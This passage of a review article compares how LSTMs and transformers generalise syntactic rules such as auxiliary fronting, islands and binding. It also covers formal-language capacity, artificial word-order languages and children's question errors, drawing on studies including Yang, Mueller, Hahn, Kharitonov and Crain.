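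When the two rules gave different answers for a statement, both architectures followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. Earlier training on the whole corpus made the LSTMs modestly more hierarchical and the transformers less so. Their behaviour also depended on which auxiliaries the statement contained. With *can* and *do*, the transformers usually fronted whichever came first. With *have* and *did*, they usually fronted the same auxiliary regardless of position, and with *have* and *has*, they usually began the question with neither. Frank and Mathis's simple RNN had shown a similar dependence.

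Yedetore and colleagues concluded that learning the hierarchical rule from text like this takes a stronger bias than either architecture has. The similarity of the scores matters more for comparing the architectures than their level. Yedetore and colleagues took this similarity as a sign that the shared training text had driven the results, and on questions there was no gap to attribute to recurrence or attention. However, their corpus was near the low end of what a child hears by the age of three, so both architectures might have done better with more text.

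### From 10 to 100 million words

Yang and colleagues tested larger corpora. Three had 10, 30 and 50 million words, roughly the range that children hear by the age of five, and one had 100 million. About three-quarters of the text in the three smaller corpora was transcribed speech, including film subtitles and conversations with children, and the rest was simple writing. They also built Wikipedia corpora of the same sizes.

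Their benchmark covers four constructions that linguists have used to argue from the poverty of the stimulus:

- **Questions**, with a relative clause on the subject as in the pair above.
- **Islands**, phrases from which a question word cannot move. *Who did he trust Jack after seeing?* is ungrammatical because *who* belongs inside the phrase beginning with *after*.
- **Binding**, the rule that a reflexive refers to someone in its own clause, as in *the boy said the girl likes herself*.
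- ***Wanna***, which can replace *want to* in *When do you wanna laugh?* but not in *Who do you wanna laugh?*, where *who* is the one laughing.

There are nine subcategories, each with 500 minimal pairs generated from templates. The models were transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, LSTMs and 5-gram models, with three random seeds for each neural network. Yang and colleagues chose the size of each neural network through pilot runs, so the comparison is between tuned models with different numbers of weights.

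To test learning from indirect evidence, they removed every question with a relative clause on the subject, about 0.22 per cent of sentences, and every sentence with a reflexive after two or more nouns or pronouns, about 0.07 per cent. They also made a second version of each corpus with such sentences put back at their natural rate. A manual check of 1,000 remaining questions with at least two auxiliaries found none that showed the hierarchical rule directly.

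The table gives the percentage of correct choices after training on 50 million words without the direct evidence.

| | Transformer | LSTM | 5-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 72.2 | 82.9 | 61.4 |
| Questions | 53.8 | 45.8 | 56.9 |
| Binding | 65.1 | 55.4 | 43.1 |
| *Wanna* | 84.9 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| Average of the four constructions | 69.0 | 61.9 | 59.0 |
| Average of the nine subcategories | 65.9 | 62.3 | 57.3 |
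| Perplexity on new text (lower is better) | 78.8 | 97.1 | 185.6 |

The transformers lead by 7.1 points on the average of the four constructions. Most of that lead comes from *wanna*. Without it, the averages are 63.7 for the transformers and 61.4 for the LSTMs. Averaging over the nine subcategories also halves the lead, because *wanna* then counts for a ninth of the average instead of a quarter. With 30 million words, the LSTMs led on *wanna* by 78.1 to 70.1 and were slightly ahead on the overall average.

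*Wanna* is also the construction that provides the least evidence about structure. Only the question word differs in each pair, so a model can be right or wrong depending on which question words tend to go with which verbs, as Yang and colleagues point out. All 500 pairs come from two templates, so a small change in these tendencies can reverse hundreds of answers. The 5-gram model scored 74.6 per cent when trained on the 50-million-word corpus without direct evidence and 5.8 per cent when trained on the version that included it, although the filter did not target *wanna*.

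When the direct evidence was missing, the LSTMs were 6 to 11 points ahead of the transformers on islands at all three sizes. At 50 million words, the difference came mainly from questions out of a relative clause, such as *What did Ruth who helped like the girl?* The LSTMs rejected these 65.5 per cent of the time and the transformers 41.6 per cent, but the LSTMs' score had a standard deviation of 15 points over the three seeds. After training on Wikipedia, however, the transformers were ahead on islands at 10, 30 and 50 million words.

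Similar caution applies to the binding scores. In most of the easier pairs, a model can choose the right reflexive by matching it to the nearest noun. The harder pairs mention three people, two of whom match the wrong reflexive, as in the ungrammatical *The boy said that John's sister likes himself*. On these pairs, the transformers scored 50.3 per cent and the LSTMs 36.7 per cent at 50 million words. The transformers lead on binding overall, but their score combines a good result on pairs that a linear rule can mostly solve with a chance-level result on the harder ones.

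### What the question scores do to a ranking

Yes/no questions are the construction for which the earlier experiments ranked the architectures, so Yang and colleagues' scores on them matter most here.

| Training text | Transformer | LSTM | 5-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly speech, 10 million words, no direct evidence | 55.7 | 53.4 | 60.7 |
| Mostly speech, 30 million words, no direct evidence | 54.7 | 50.6 | 56.8 |
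| Mostly speech, 50 million words, no direct evidence | 53.8 | 45.8 | 56.9 |
| Speech and writing, 100 million words, unfiltered | 51.9 | 45.1 | 57.5 |
| Wikipedia, 10 million words | 61.0 | 56.2 | 57.5 |
| Wikipedia, 100 million words | 60.4 | 53.8 | 47.0 |

The transformers scored 1.5 to 8 points higher than the LSTMs on questions in every corpus that Yang and colleagues built, which is the opposite of Petty and Frank's ranking. But in the first four rows the 5-gram model beats both. That model predicts each word from only the four before it, so it cannot connect a fronted auxiliary to a main verb eight words later. A test on which it comes first is not measuring a bias towards phrases and clauses, at least at this level of performance. The differences of a few points between the neural networks may come from the same local statistics.

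The networks did not come closer to the hierarchical rule with more text. When the text was mostly speech, both scored lower on questions at 100 million words than at 10 million, even though the largest corpus contained the direct evidence. Many of these scores differ significantly from 50 per cent by Yang and colleagues' tests, which treat each of the 1,500 question pairs as a separate observation. Since all the pairs come from a few templates, the tests probably overstate the evidence. Even a model with a significant score of 53.8 per cent chooses the linear rule's question almost half the time.

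The ranking of the architectures here depends on the construction, the amount of text and even how the scores are averaged. A general ranking would require an argument for why one construction should count more than another. The transformers had lower perplexity than the LSTMs at every size but still did worse on islands, so lower perplexity is not such an argument.

The effect of removing direct evidence supports Patil and colleagues' conclusion. On the three constructions other than *wanna*, both architectures lost less than one point on average, although the small loss on questions shows little because both were close to guessing there. Averaged over all four constructions and the three corpus sizes, the transformers scored 2 points higher without the direct evidence than with it, and the LSTMs 2 points lower. This doesn't show that only the LSTMs needed direct evidence, because nearly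 all of the difference comes from *wanna*, for which there was none to remove.

Yang and colleagues also asked whether building structure into a transformer would help. They trained a Tree-Planted Transformer on the 10-million-word corpus. Training pushes this model's attention to follow the links in a parse of each sentence. It did best on three general benchmarks of grammar, but on the four constructions its advantage over an ordinary transformer was much smaller and came mainly from questions. Another version first learned an artificial language of nested brackets, which helped with islands when combined with a temporary preference for recent words. No single change helped with everything. McCoy and colleagues' tree-structured GRU had been more consistent, but it was given the correct parse of each sentence in both training and testing.

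### A bias that comes from the text

The ambiguous-training test can also measure what a network has learned from natural text. In 2022, Mueller and colleagues took transformers pretrained on very large collections of text and trained them further on ambiguous questions. They used the standard measure, first-word accuracy on the generalisation set. As a control, they replaced each network's weights with random numbers and trained it on the same questions for up to 500 passes, fifty times as many as the original.

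| Network | With pretraining (average during training) | Same design, random weights (highest during training) |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| mT5 (multilingual) | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| BART | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| mBART (multilingual) | 0.59 | 0.48 |

The control keeps the architecture and removes only what the network had learned from text, so the preference for the hierarchical rule must have come from pretraining. It does not show that the architecture is biased towards the linear rule, because the randomised networks never produced complete correct questions on the generalisation set, and their first words followed neither rule consistently. Mueller and colleagues suggest that networks of this size may need far more examples to settle on any rule.

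The pretrained networks might have learned the structure-dependent rule directly from their training text. To check, Mueller and colleagues searched 118 million English sentences from mT5's training text for statements next to the corresponding questions. They found 13 genuine cases with two auxiliaries, all of which fitted the linear rule. They estimated that mT5's entire English training text contained about two pairs that would distinguish the linear rule from the structure-dependent one. That estimate covers only adjacent statements and questions. By Yang and colleagues' definition, a question such as *Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?* is direct evidence on its own, and billions of sentences must contain many of these. The pretrained networks may well have learned from direct evidence, though not from statement–question pairs.

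Mueller and Linzen then asked which text creates this bias. They pretrained their own T5-style transformers and fine-tuned them on the ambiguous questions with five random seeds. After 5 million words of child-directed speech, the best network had a first-word accuracy of 0.73. The same architecture scored 0.46 after about 10 million words of Wikipedia. To get above 0.5, the networks needed 100 million words of general web text or Simple English Wikipedia, or a billion words of ordinary Wikipedia. Adding the child-directed speech to 100 million words of web text did not help, as accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.60.

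Depth also affected accuracy. Networks pretrained on speech to children scored 0.49, 0.58, 0.73 and 0.70 with 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers in both the encoder and the decoder. In a comparison of larger, published T5 models, adding layers improved accuracy far more than widening them did. But each of Mueller and Linzen's own networks was pretrained only once, so the five seeds capture variation from the later training but not from pretraining.

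Yedetore and colleagues' transformers learned from a similar amount of the same kind of text as Mueller and Linzen's, but still followed the linear rule. Mueller and Linzen's networks were deeper and learned to restore missing stretches of text, with encoders that could use words on both sides of a gap. Their later training had 100,000 artificial examples, including copied statements with a relative clause on the subject, whereas Yedetore and colleagues used about a tenth as many pairs, taken from real conversation. Yang and colleagues' models, however, did better on questions after training on Wikipedia than on speech. The kind of text that favours the hierarchical rule seems to depend on how the network learns from it and how the experimenter tests it.

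These results don't compare transformers with recurrent networks directly, because neither Mueller and colleagues nor Mueller and Linzen pretrained an LSTM. Yedetore and colleagues pretrained both on the same corpus with the same objective, and the hierarchical preference rose a little in LSTMs and fell in transformers. When a pretrained transformer outscores an LSTM trained from scratch, as T5 does with 0.87 against 0.11, the difference combines the effects of architecture and pretraining text.

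### Why GPT-5.4's score says little about architecture

Yang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to check that the benchmark has clear answers. The model chose the grammatical sentence at least 91.6 per cent of the time in all nine subcategories. On questions, where their own transformers had been close to guessing, it scored between 96.8 and 99.8 per cent. These scores are good evidence that the benchmark's answers are clear.

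Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 differently from the other models, though. They gave it both sentences and asked it to answer A or B for the grammatical one, whereas they scored the other models on the perplexity of each sentence separately. GPT-5.4 could therefore draw on explicit knowledge of grammar, including any textbook discussion of these constructions, as well as on its tendency to produce one sentence more than the other. It was also trained on far more text than any other model in the comparison, and was further trained to answer questions.

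GPT-2's results help separate some of these factors, since Yang and colleagues scored it by perplexity like the rest. It has the same design as their larger transformers but learned from 40 gigabytes of text, while they learned from 100 million words of speech and simple writing. GPT-2 scored 78.7 per cent on questions and 95.1 on islands, compared with 51.9 and 81.5 for those transformers, so the improvement came from the amount and kind of text. On *wanna*, which is rare in writing, GPT-2 scored only 43.6 per cent. GPT-5.4's results could show whether attention favours structure-dependent rules only if compared with those of an LSTM trained the same way, and Yang and colleagues' largest LSTMs learned from 100 million words.

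## What a network can represent, what it learns easily and what it prefers

An LSTM might front the wrong auxiliary because no setting of its weights would produce the correct question. It might be able to represent the hierarchical rule but learn it too slowly to find suitable weights before training ended. Or it might learn the hierarchical rule readily from questions that require it, but still prefer the linear rule when the training questions fit both.

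Capacity, ease of learning and preference need different methods. Researchers establish capacity by proof, or by constructing weights that solve a task. They measure ease of learning with training data that allow only one right answer, and record how much data a network needs or how well it predicts new examples. They measure preference with training data that allow several answers, as in the ambiguous-training test.

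### Capacity: nested brackets

Agreement across centre-embedded clauses works like matching brackets. If `[` and `]` stand for a plural subject and verb, and `(` and `)` for a singular subject and verb, then *the newts that the yak that the seals amuse likes swim* becomes `[([])]`. Each verb has to agree with the most recent subject that still lacks a verb. The ungrammatical *the yak that the newts likes swim* becomes `([)]`, in which every bracket has a partner but the pairs cross.

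A recurrent network has to keep the list of open brackets in its state, so it faces the same kind of limit as in copying. With $k$ types of bracket and $D$ of them open, there are $k^D$ possible lists, and a state of $m$ bits can tell them apart only if

$$2^m \geq k^D, \quad \text{that is,} \quad m \geq D \log_2 k$$

A state of fixed size therefore cannot handle nesting of arbitrary depth. Older proofs that recurrent networks can compute anything avoid this limit by assuming unlimited precision. Weiss and colleagues point out that one such proof stores a stack in the digits of a single number, and that a 32-bit number has room for only about 15 items.

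Human sentences need far less memory than unlimited nesting would. Centre-embedded clauses rarely go more than three deep, according to work cited in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021). If a network has to remember whether each subject still waiting for its verb is singular or plural, and there are at most three such subjects, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible lists, which fit into four bits. John Hewitt and colleagues proved in 2020 that a recurrent network with memory proportional to $D \log k$ can handle $k$ types of bracket nested up to depth $D$, and that no recurrent network can manage with less.

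If there is one type of bracket, the network needs only the length of the list. An LSTM can keep this count in one entry of its cell state, as long as the forget and input gates open fully.

Weiss and colleagues checked whether training finds this solution. They trained an LSTM and a GRU with ten units each to recognise strings of $n$ *a*'s followed by $n$ *b*'s, with $n$ up to 100. The LSTM judged such strings correctly up to about $n = 256$, and one entry of its cell state counted up and then down. The GRU made errors within the training range, accepting strings with one *b* too many once $n$ passed 38. On 1,000 random test strings, the LSTM scored 100 per cent and the GRU 87 per cent. But counting does not solve agreement, because `([)]` has the right number of each bracket even though they are wrongly nested.

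Transformers have a different limit. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) studies hard attention, a simplified form of attention in which each head copies from the one position with the highest score. It proves that for any such transformer, one can fix a small share of the input symbols so that the output depends on only a handful of the others, however long the input. The proof works layer by layer, fixing the few symbols that attract the highest scores so that the heads copy almost nothing else.

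This rules out parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s. Changing any single digit changes the answer, but on a long enough string, some digits don't affect the network's output. A similar argument rules out recognising well-nested brackets, even with only one type of bracket. A simple RNN, by contrast, can compute parity at any length, because it only has to store whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd.

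Hahn's method does not apply to strings of *a*'s followed by an equal number of *b*'s. A hard-attention transformer can recognise these by finding the end of the string and then looking for a *b* in the first half or an *a* in the second, while an LSTM can recognise them by counting. Hahn's results extend to ordinary soft attention only with extra assumptions about how smoothly the output changes with the input. Yao and colleagues note that layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step, can violate these assumptions.

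Transformers can also handle nesting if it has a maximum depth. Yao and colleagues constructed one that does this with two layers. At each position, the first layer computes the current depth, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The second layer finds the most recent opening bracket at that depth, which is the one that must close next. In `([]`, the depths are 1, 2 and 1, so the second layer finds `(` and the network can predict `)`.

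This transformer needs memory proportional to $\log k$ at each position, whatever the depth $D$, whereas a recurrent network's memory has to grow with $D$. But the transformer has to represent positions more precisely as the input gets longer. Transformers with the usual learned or sine-and-cosine position vectors did not generalise well to strings longer than those in training, while transformers given a single number for position, the position divided by the string's length, generalised almost perfectly.

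Both families can therefore represent the nesting found in human sentences. No sentence in the question task has a clause inside another clause's modifier, so the families' limits at unbounded depth can't explain their scores on it.

### What trained networks do on formal languages

Proving that a network can represent a solution does not show that training will find it. Grégoire Delétang and colleagues tested this in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2023) by training 20,910 networks on 15 tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the memory needed to recognise them. Regular languages, such as parity, need a fixed amount, context-free languages need a stack, and context-sensitive languages need more than a stack.

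Delétang and colleagues tested the networks on longer strings than those in training. Simple RNNs and transformers failed on non-regular tasks, while LSTMs also solved tasks that require counting. Only networks with an added stack or tape succeeded on context-free and context-sensitive tasks. Many of the failing networks had fitted their training data perfectly.

In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Alexandra Butoi and colleagues (2025) trained simple RNNs, LSTMs and transformers to accept or reject strings. The recurrent networks often did better than the transformers. Adding a second objective, such as predicting the next symbol, helped in some cases, but no single objective was best for every language and architecture.

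### Ease of learning: languages that differ only in word order

English and Japanese differ in vocabulary, grammar and available texts as well as word order, so a network's scores on the two languages don't show which order is easier to learn. Researchers have therefore created languages that differ only in word order.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen (2019), in *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages*, rearranged the subject, verb and object in about 35,000 parsed English sentences. They removed one verb from each sentence and trained a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the words on both sides of the gap, to tell whether the verb's subject and object were singular or plural. They averaged the results of four runs for each word order.

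| Word order | Sentences with a misleading noun in between | Accuracy on the subject's number |
|---|---|---|
| SVO (as in English) | 13% | 95.4% |
| SOV (as in Japanese) | 78% | 90.6% |
| VSO | 7% | 95.1% |
| VOS | 70% | 89.5% |
| OSV | 15% | 93.6% |
| OVS | 8% | 95.7% |

A misleading noun is a subject or object that stands between a verb and the noun the verb agrees with, and differs from that noun in number. The LSTM did worst on the two word orders that put the object between the subject and the verb. Its accuracy did not match how common each word order is among human languages, since it scored best on OVS, which only about 1 per cent of languages use.

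Ravfogel and colleagues left the order inside English phrases unchanged, which might have favoured orders close to English. White and Cotterell (2021), in *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages*, avoided this by writing a small grammar with made-up words. Six switches each reversed the order of particular parts, such as adjective and noun, giving 64 languages that differed only in word order. White and Cotterell trained ten LSTMs and ten transformers on each language and measured perplexity on new sentences.

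The LSTMs did almost equally well on all 64 languages, while the transformers' perplexity varied considerably. Neither pattern matched human languages. The transformers predicted the rare OVS order about as well as SOV, the most common one.

White and Cotterell's evaluation may explain why their result seems to contradict that of Ravfogel and colleagues, whose LSTM was sensitive to word order. White and Cotterell measured perplexity, which averages over every word, so a small loss on verbs after a misleading noun may hardly show. They also tested on sentences drawn from the same grammar as the training set, with the same range of lengths.

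In *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2025) tested longer sentences as well. They built 96 languages, including VSO and OSV orders that White and Cotterell's grammar could not produce. For each language they trained three simple RNNs, three LSTMs and three transformers on 80,000 sentences of three to eight words.

On new sentences of that length, the LSTMs' average perplexity was between 38 and 39 for all six orders of subject, verb and object, much as White and Cotterell had found. On sentences of 11 to 20 words, it ranged from 132 for SOV to 208 for VOS. Word order therefore affected the LSTMs mostly when they had to generalise to longer sentences.

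El-Naggar and colleagues then correlated each language's perplexity with how common its word order is among the world's languages. A negative correlation means that common orders were easier for the network to predict. On the longest sentences, the correlation was −0.43 for the simple RNN and −0.33 for the LSTM. The transformer's correlation was −0.28 on short sentences and weaker on longer ones. They suggest that human languages favour orders that suit a limited working memory, and that a simple RNN, which has neither gates nor attention, comes closest to that limit.

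The evidence for this explanation is moderate. A correlation of −0.43 accounts for about 19 per cent of the variation between languages. On short sentences the simple RNN's correlation was slightly positive, and on sentences with one relative clause inside another no architecture had a significant correlation. When the networks had to choose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, all three correlated weakly with human word orders, from 0.03 to 0.28. The frequency of a word order is only an indirect measure of how easily people learn it, because history and the needs of communication affect it too.

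### Impossible languages and single runs

Related work compares English with altered versions that no human language resembles. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) trained GPT-2 transformers and LSTMs on ordinary English, on reversed sentences, and on sentences with an added *not*, placed first if the sentence had an even number of words and last if it had an odd number. No known language places negation by counting words.

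On 10,000 simple sentences, GPT-2 ended with a loss of 0.83 on English, 1.63 with the counted negation and 1.81 on reversed sentences. On about 100 million words of text, its losses were 2.81, 2.73 and 3.54 respectively. The LSTMs did about equally well on all versions. Transformers therefore seem to have a bias towards human languages that LSTMs lack.

The study had only one run for each combination of network, language and data set. With the larger data set, the counted negation had a lower final loss than English but a higher minimum loss (2.27 against 2.20), so the ranking depends on which loss is used. The confidence intervals describe how much the loss fluctuated within a run, not how much it would vary between seeds. The study recommends at least five seeds per condition.

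The large gap on reversed sentences is the most likely to replicate. It is informative because reversing a sentence loses no information, so an ideal learner should in principle predict both versions equally well. But it would show only that GPT-2 learns English faster than reversed English, not that GPT-2 prefers structure-dependent rules when the data also fit other rules.

### Ease of learning: keeping track of a state

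Parity is a simple case of state tracking, which means updating a piece of information as new items arrive, as someone does when following a chess game from a list of moves. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how many examples networks need to learn a state-tracking task. Each example was a list of numbers, and the network had to give their sum modulo $m$, which is the remainder when the sum is divided by $m$. With $m = 2$ this is parity.

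For each condition, Ebrahimi and colleagues searched for the smallest training set on which at least one of 15 runs (five seeds at each of three learning rates) learned the task almost perfectly. The table gives these sizes for parity on lists of 2 to 10 digits. The transformer had six layers and the LSTM had one.

| What the network learned to output | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| only the final answer | 549 | 21 |
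| all the running totals, after the whole list | 198 | 692 |
| the running total at each digit | 313 | 4 |

Only 2,044 such lists exist, so a transformer trained on final answers needed more than a quarter of them, while the LSTM needed about 1 per cent. With lists of up to 20 digits, the transformer did not learn from final answers with any training set size, and the LSTM needed 64 examples. In the middle row, the transformer needed fewer examples than the LSTM, which had to recall the whole list after reading it. Networks with fixed-size states have the same difficulty with copying.

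Ebrahimi and colleagues explain the LSTM's advantage by what they call an "induction bias", after the step from one case to the next in a mathematical proof. A recurrent network has to update its state at every item, and it uses the same weights each time, so whatever it learns from short lists also applies to long ones. They tested this by comparing the data needed for separate networks, one for each length $n$, with the data needed for one network that handles all lengths up to $L$:

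$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}}$$

Here $N_n$ is the smallest sufficient training set for length $n$, and $N_{\text{joint}}$ is the one for all lengths together. A value above 1 means that what a network learns at one length helps at others. For addition modulo 5, the LSTM's value was well above 1, except when it wrote the running totals after the list. The transformer's value was around 1 or lower. It fell to 0.28 when the transformer wrote the totals after the list, so one transformer for all lengths needed more than three times as much data as separate transformers for each length. The networks with high values were also the ones that generalised to longer lists.

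*Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (Chang and Bisk, 2025) reports a similar difference for counting. Traditional recurrent networks easily extended counting to larger numbers, while whether transformers did so depended on the type of position vector.

These are best-case figures, because one successful run out of 15 was enough. They also provide little evidence about grammar, because updating at every word suits the linear rule, which needs only the first auxiliary, at least as well as the hierarchical rule, which needs a record of open clauses.

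### Preference: learning from one to four examples

The data in these experiments determine the right answer. In contrast, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, trained networks on so few examples that many rules fitted. They compared LSTMs with and without attention, transformers, and convolutional networks, which combine each symbol with its close neighbours. All were encoder-decoder networks, and they trained each one with 100 random seeds.

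In one task, the only training example mapped 40 *a*'s to 40 *b*'s. The networks then received inputs of 30 to 50 *a*'s. A network that had learned to count would produce one *b* for each *a*, while one that had memorised the example would always produce 40 *b*'s.

Another task had four training examples, in which four copies of a symbol appeared on each side of a middle symbol, as in `aaaabaaaa`. The answer was the middle symbol, which is also the fifth from the left. Choosing the middle symbol and choosing the fifth can give different answers on strings with two to six symbols on each side. Kharitonov and Chaabouni call the first rule hierarchical and the second linear. The table gives the percentage of runs that followed each rule on every test string.

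| Network | Counts | Memorises | Middle symbol | Fifth symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 100 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| LSTM with attention | 99 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Transformer | 0 | over 97 | 69 | 0 |
| Convolutional network | 0 | over 90 | 0 | 100 |

The LSTMs' preference for counting after a single example depends on the example's length. When they trained on 10 *a*'s, none counted correctly throughout. In a third task, the training example's output was twice as long as its input. After training on an input of 10 symbols, 95 per cent of the LSTMs without attention always added 10 symbols to the input's length. After training on an input of 20 symbols, 94 per cent doubled the length. The transformers memorised in every run.

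Most LSTM runs on the middle-symbol task followed neither rule perfectly, so Kharitonov and Chaabouni added a finer measure, description length. They extend the training set with new examples that follow one of the rules, a block at a time, and record how surprised the network is by each block before it trains on it:

$$L = -\sum_{t=2}^{k} \log p_{t-1}(y_t \mid x_t) + c$$

Here $p_{t-1}$ is the probability given by the network after training on the earlier blocks, and $c$ is the same for every rule. A lower $L$ means that the rule comes more naturally to the network. LSTMs without attention had an $L$ of 31.0 for the middle-symbol rule and 61.8 for the fifth-symbol rule, while transformers had 4.8 and 35.0. Because the network keeps learning as the blocks arrive, $L$ reflects both preference and ease of learning.

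Petty and Frank found the opposite ranking, with transformers following the linear rule on questions even more firmly than recurrent networks. Kharitonov and Chaabouni's LSTM results similarly conflict with those McCoy and colleagues reported in 2020. Kharitonov and Chaabouni attribute the difference to dropout, which they set at 0.5 and McCoy and colleagues set at 0.1. Their networks also moved towards the linear rule at low dropout rates.

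The transformers' 69 per cent is weak evidence of a hierarchical preference, because a network can find the middle symbol in every test string without nesting or counting. It can pick the symbol that differs from the rest or, if all the symbols are the same, repeat that symbol. Attention is well suited to this rule. Li and colleagues' bracket task does distinguish nesting from comparing totals, and most of the one-layer transformers in that task only compared totals.

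### One network under several tests

Ravfogel and colleagues tested both how easily the same LSTM learned a rule and which rule it preferred. Trained on the full SOV data, it identified the subject's number correctly 90.6 per cent of the time, so it could represent and learn the rule. They then removed every sentence with a direct object from the training data. The remaining sentences fitted both the rule that the subject is the clause's first main noun and the rule that it is the noun closest to the verb.

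On sentences like *the man the apples eats*, where the object differs in number from the subject, accuracy fell to about 60 per cent. In VOS order it fell from 89.5 to 48.3 per cent. When subject and object had the same number, accuracy stayed above 92 per cent, so the new sentence type did not itself cause the drop.

Ravfogel and colleagues call this strong evidence of a bias towards recent words. The bias is only partial, since a network that always chose the closest noun would have scored near zero. Like McCoy and colleagues' GRU, the LSTM could learn a rule from unambiguous data without preferring it when the data were ambiguous.

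A network that can represent an exact solution may not learn it. An LSTM can count without error, but the one Weiss and colleagues trained failed on long strings because its gates did not open completely. If an LSTM adds 0.99 for each *a* and subtracts 0.98 for each *b*, for example, the error grows with every pair.

A network that learns a task at some input lengths may not be able to compute it at all lengths. Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformers learned parity on lists of up to ten digits, but Hahn proved that no hard-attention transformer of fixed size can compute parity at every length.

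A network can also prefer a rule that is hard for it to learn or that it can't fully carry out. Measured by description length, the LSTMs without attention clearly preferred the middle symbol to the fifth, yet only 5 of 100 runs chose it on every test string. When there were more than four symbols on each side of the middle one, none of the architectures could reliably learn even the training examples. A GRU that adopted the counting rule from short strings would still fail on long ones.

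## What a claim of human-like generalisation requires

A network trained on ambiguous questions might front the main clause's auxiliary, as an English speaker would. Calling its bias human-like adds a comparison with people, and the network can match them in some respects but not others.

| Part of the claim | What the network would have to share with people |
|---|---|
| Final rule | fronts the same auxiliary in sentences of the withheld type |
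| Errors | makes the mistakes that learners make and avoids those they avoid |
| Input | learns from a similar amount and kind of language |
| Course of learning | goes through similar stages in the same order |
| Cause | adopts the rule because of a comparable bias |

Transformers that change their rule late show how the parts can separate. Qin and colleagues' networks all fronted the first auxiliary at the point where their loss levelled off, and only later did some of them come to prefer the main one. A child who learned this way would go through a stage of asking *Is the dog that sleeping is on the blue bench?*

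### Children's questions and their mistakes

Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, looked for that stage in thirty children aged 3 years 2 months to 5 years 11 months. Each child put questions to a Jabba the Hutt doll. One experimenter operated the doll, and the other showed pictures and gave prompts such as *Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy*. The children had three simple practice questions and then six test sentences, all with a relative clause on the subject. The part of the prompt after *if* has the word order of a statement, so the child had to turn a statement into a question, roughly as the networks do.

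The children produced 168 questions, and 60 per cent were grammatical. The younger fifteen children got 38 per cent right and the older fifteen got 80 per cent. Of the 67 ungrammatical questions, 39 had an extra auxiliary, as in *Is the boy who is being kissed by his mother is happy?* In another 15 questions, the child started again halfway, as in *Is the boy that is watching Mickey Mouse, is he happy?* No child moved the auxiliary out of the relative clause.

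In all but one of the test sentences, both auxiliaries were *is*. With two copies of *is*, fronting the main clause's auxiliary and deleting the other one gives the same question as the linear rule. McCoy, Frank and Linzen's GRU with attention sometimes made this mistake, but the children never produced such a question, so they made neither error. But the repeated *is* makes the children's doubling errors hard to interpret, because the first *is* could be a copy from either clause, or a question marker like the French *est-ce que*. Crain and Nakayama ran a second experiment on the source of these errors and concluded that children never consider linear rules.

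Finding no errors in 168 questions does not rule out a low error rate. If the answers were independent, a true rate of 1.8 per cent would produce no such errors about one time in twenty. If each child instead consistently follows one rule, the sample size is thirty children, and the study would have the same chance of missing the linear rule even if 9.5 per cent of all children held it.

Crain and Nakayama also considered other rules that would give the right answers. Fronting the last auxiliary works for all six test sentences, so they included *The big dog is scaring the cat that is shaking*, for which that rule gives *Is the big dog is scaring the cat that shaking?*, and 26 of the 28 responses were grammatical. The psychologist Steven Pinker suggested to them that children might simply avoid moving words out of clauses containing information that the speaker treats as already known, as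 relative clauses usually do. This rule fits every answer in the study. *Every boy who is tall is taught to play basketball* would test it, because its relative clause does not presuppose any particular boys, but Crain and Nakayama left that test to later research.

Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008), in *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?*, elicited more questions and found that children do occasionally make the linear error, which weakened the earlier claim that they never do. The pattern of doubling errors suggested that children were sensitive to which words often occur together in speech. Even children aged six to seven got only about 65 per cent of these questions right.

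A network with human-like errors would therefore often double the auxiliary and rarely front the one in the relative clause. The GRU with attention partly fits this pattern, since it left both auxiliaries in place in 21 per cent of its outputs. The networks that Yedetore and colleagues trained on speech to children do not fit it, because they most favoured questions that fronted the first auxiliary and deleted the main one.

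### How often children hear decisive questions

Children's preference for the main auxiliary would be weak evidence about their bias if they had often heard questions that only the hierarchical rule can produce. Pullum and Scholz argued that such questions are not rare, having found at least five among the first 500 questions in a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text. Critics replied that newspaper text is a poor guide to what young children hear.

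Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, accepted that decisive questions exist but asked whether there are enough of them. As a benchmark, they used the German and Dutch rule that the verb comes second in a main clause. Children learn this rule at a comparable age, and the sentences that show it unambiguously make up about 1.2 per cent of the data. They then counted decisive questions in the speech that two American children heard.

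| Child | Sentences | Questions | Decisive yes/no questions | Decisive *wh*-questions | Decisive share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 46,499 | 20,651 | 0 | 14 | 0.068% |
| Adam | 20,372 | 8,889 | 0 | 4 | 0.045% |

A *wh*-question such as *Where is the doll that was in the box?* counts as decisive because the linear rule would front *was* instead of *is*. Even counting such questions, the shares are about 18 and 27 times lower than the yardstick. Yang and colleagues found a higher rate, 0.22 per cent of sentences, but their corpora also include film subtitles and written stories.

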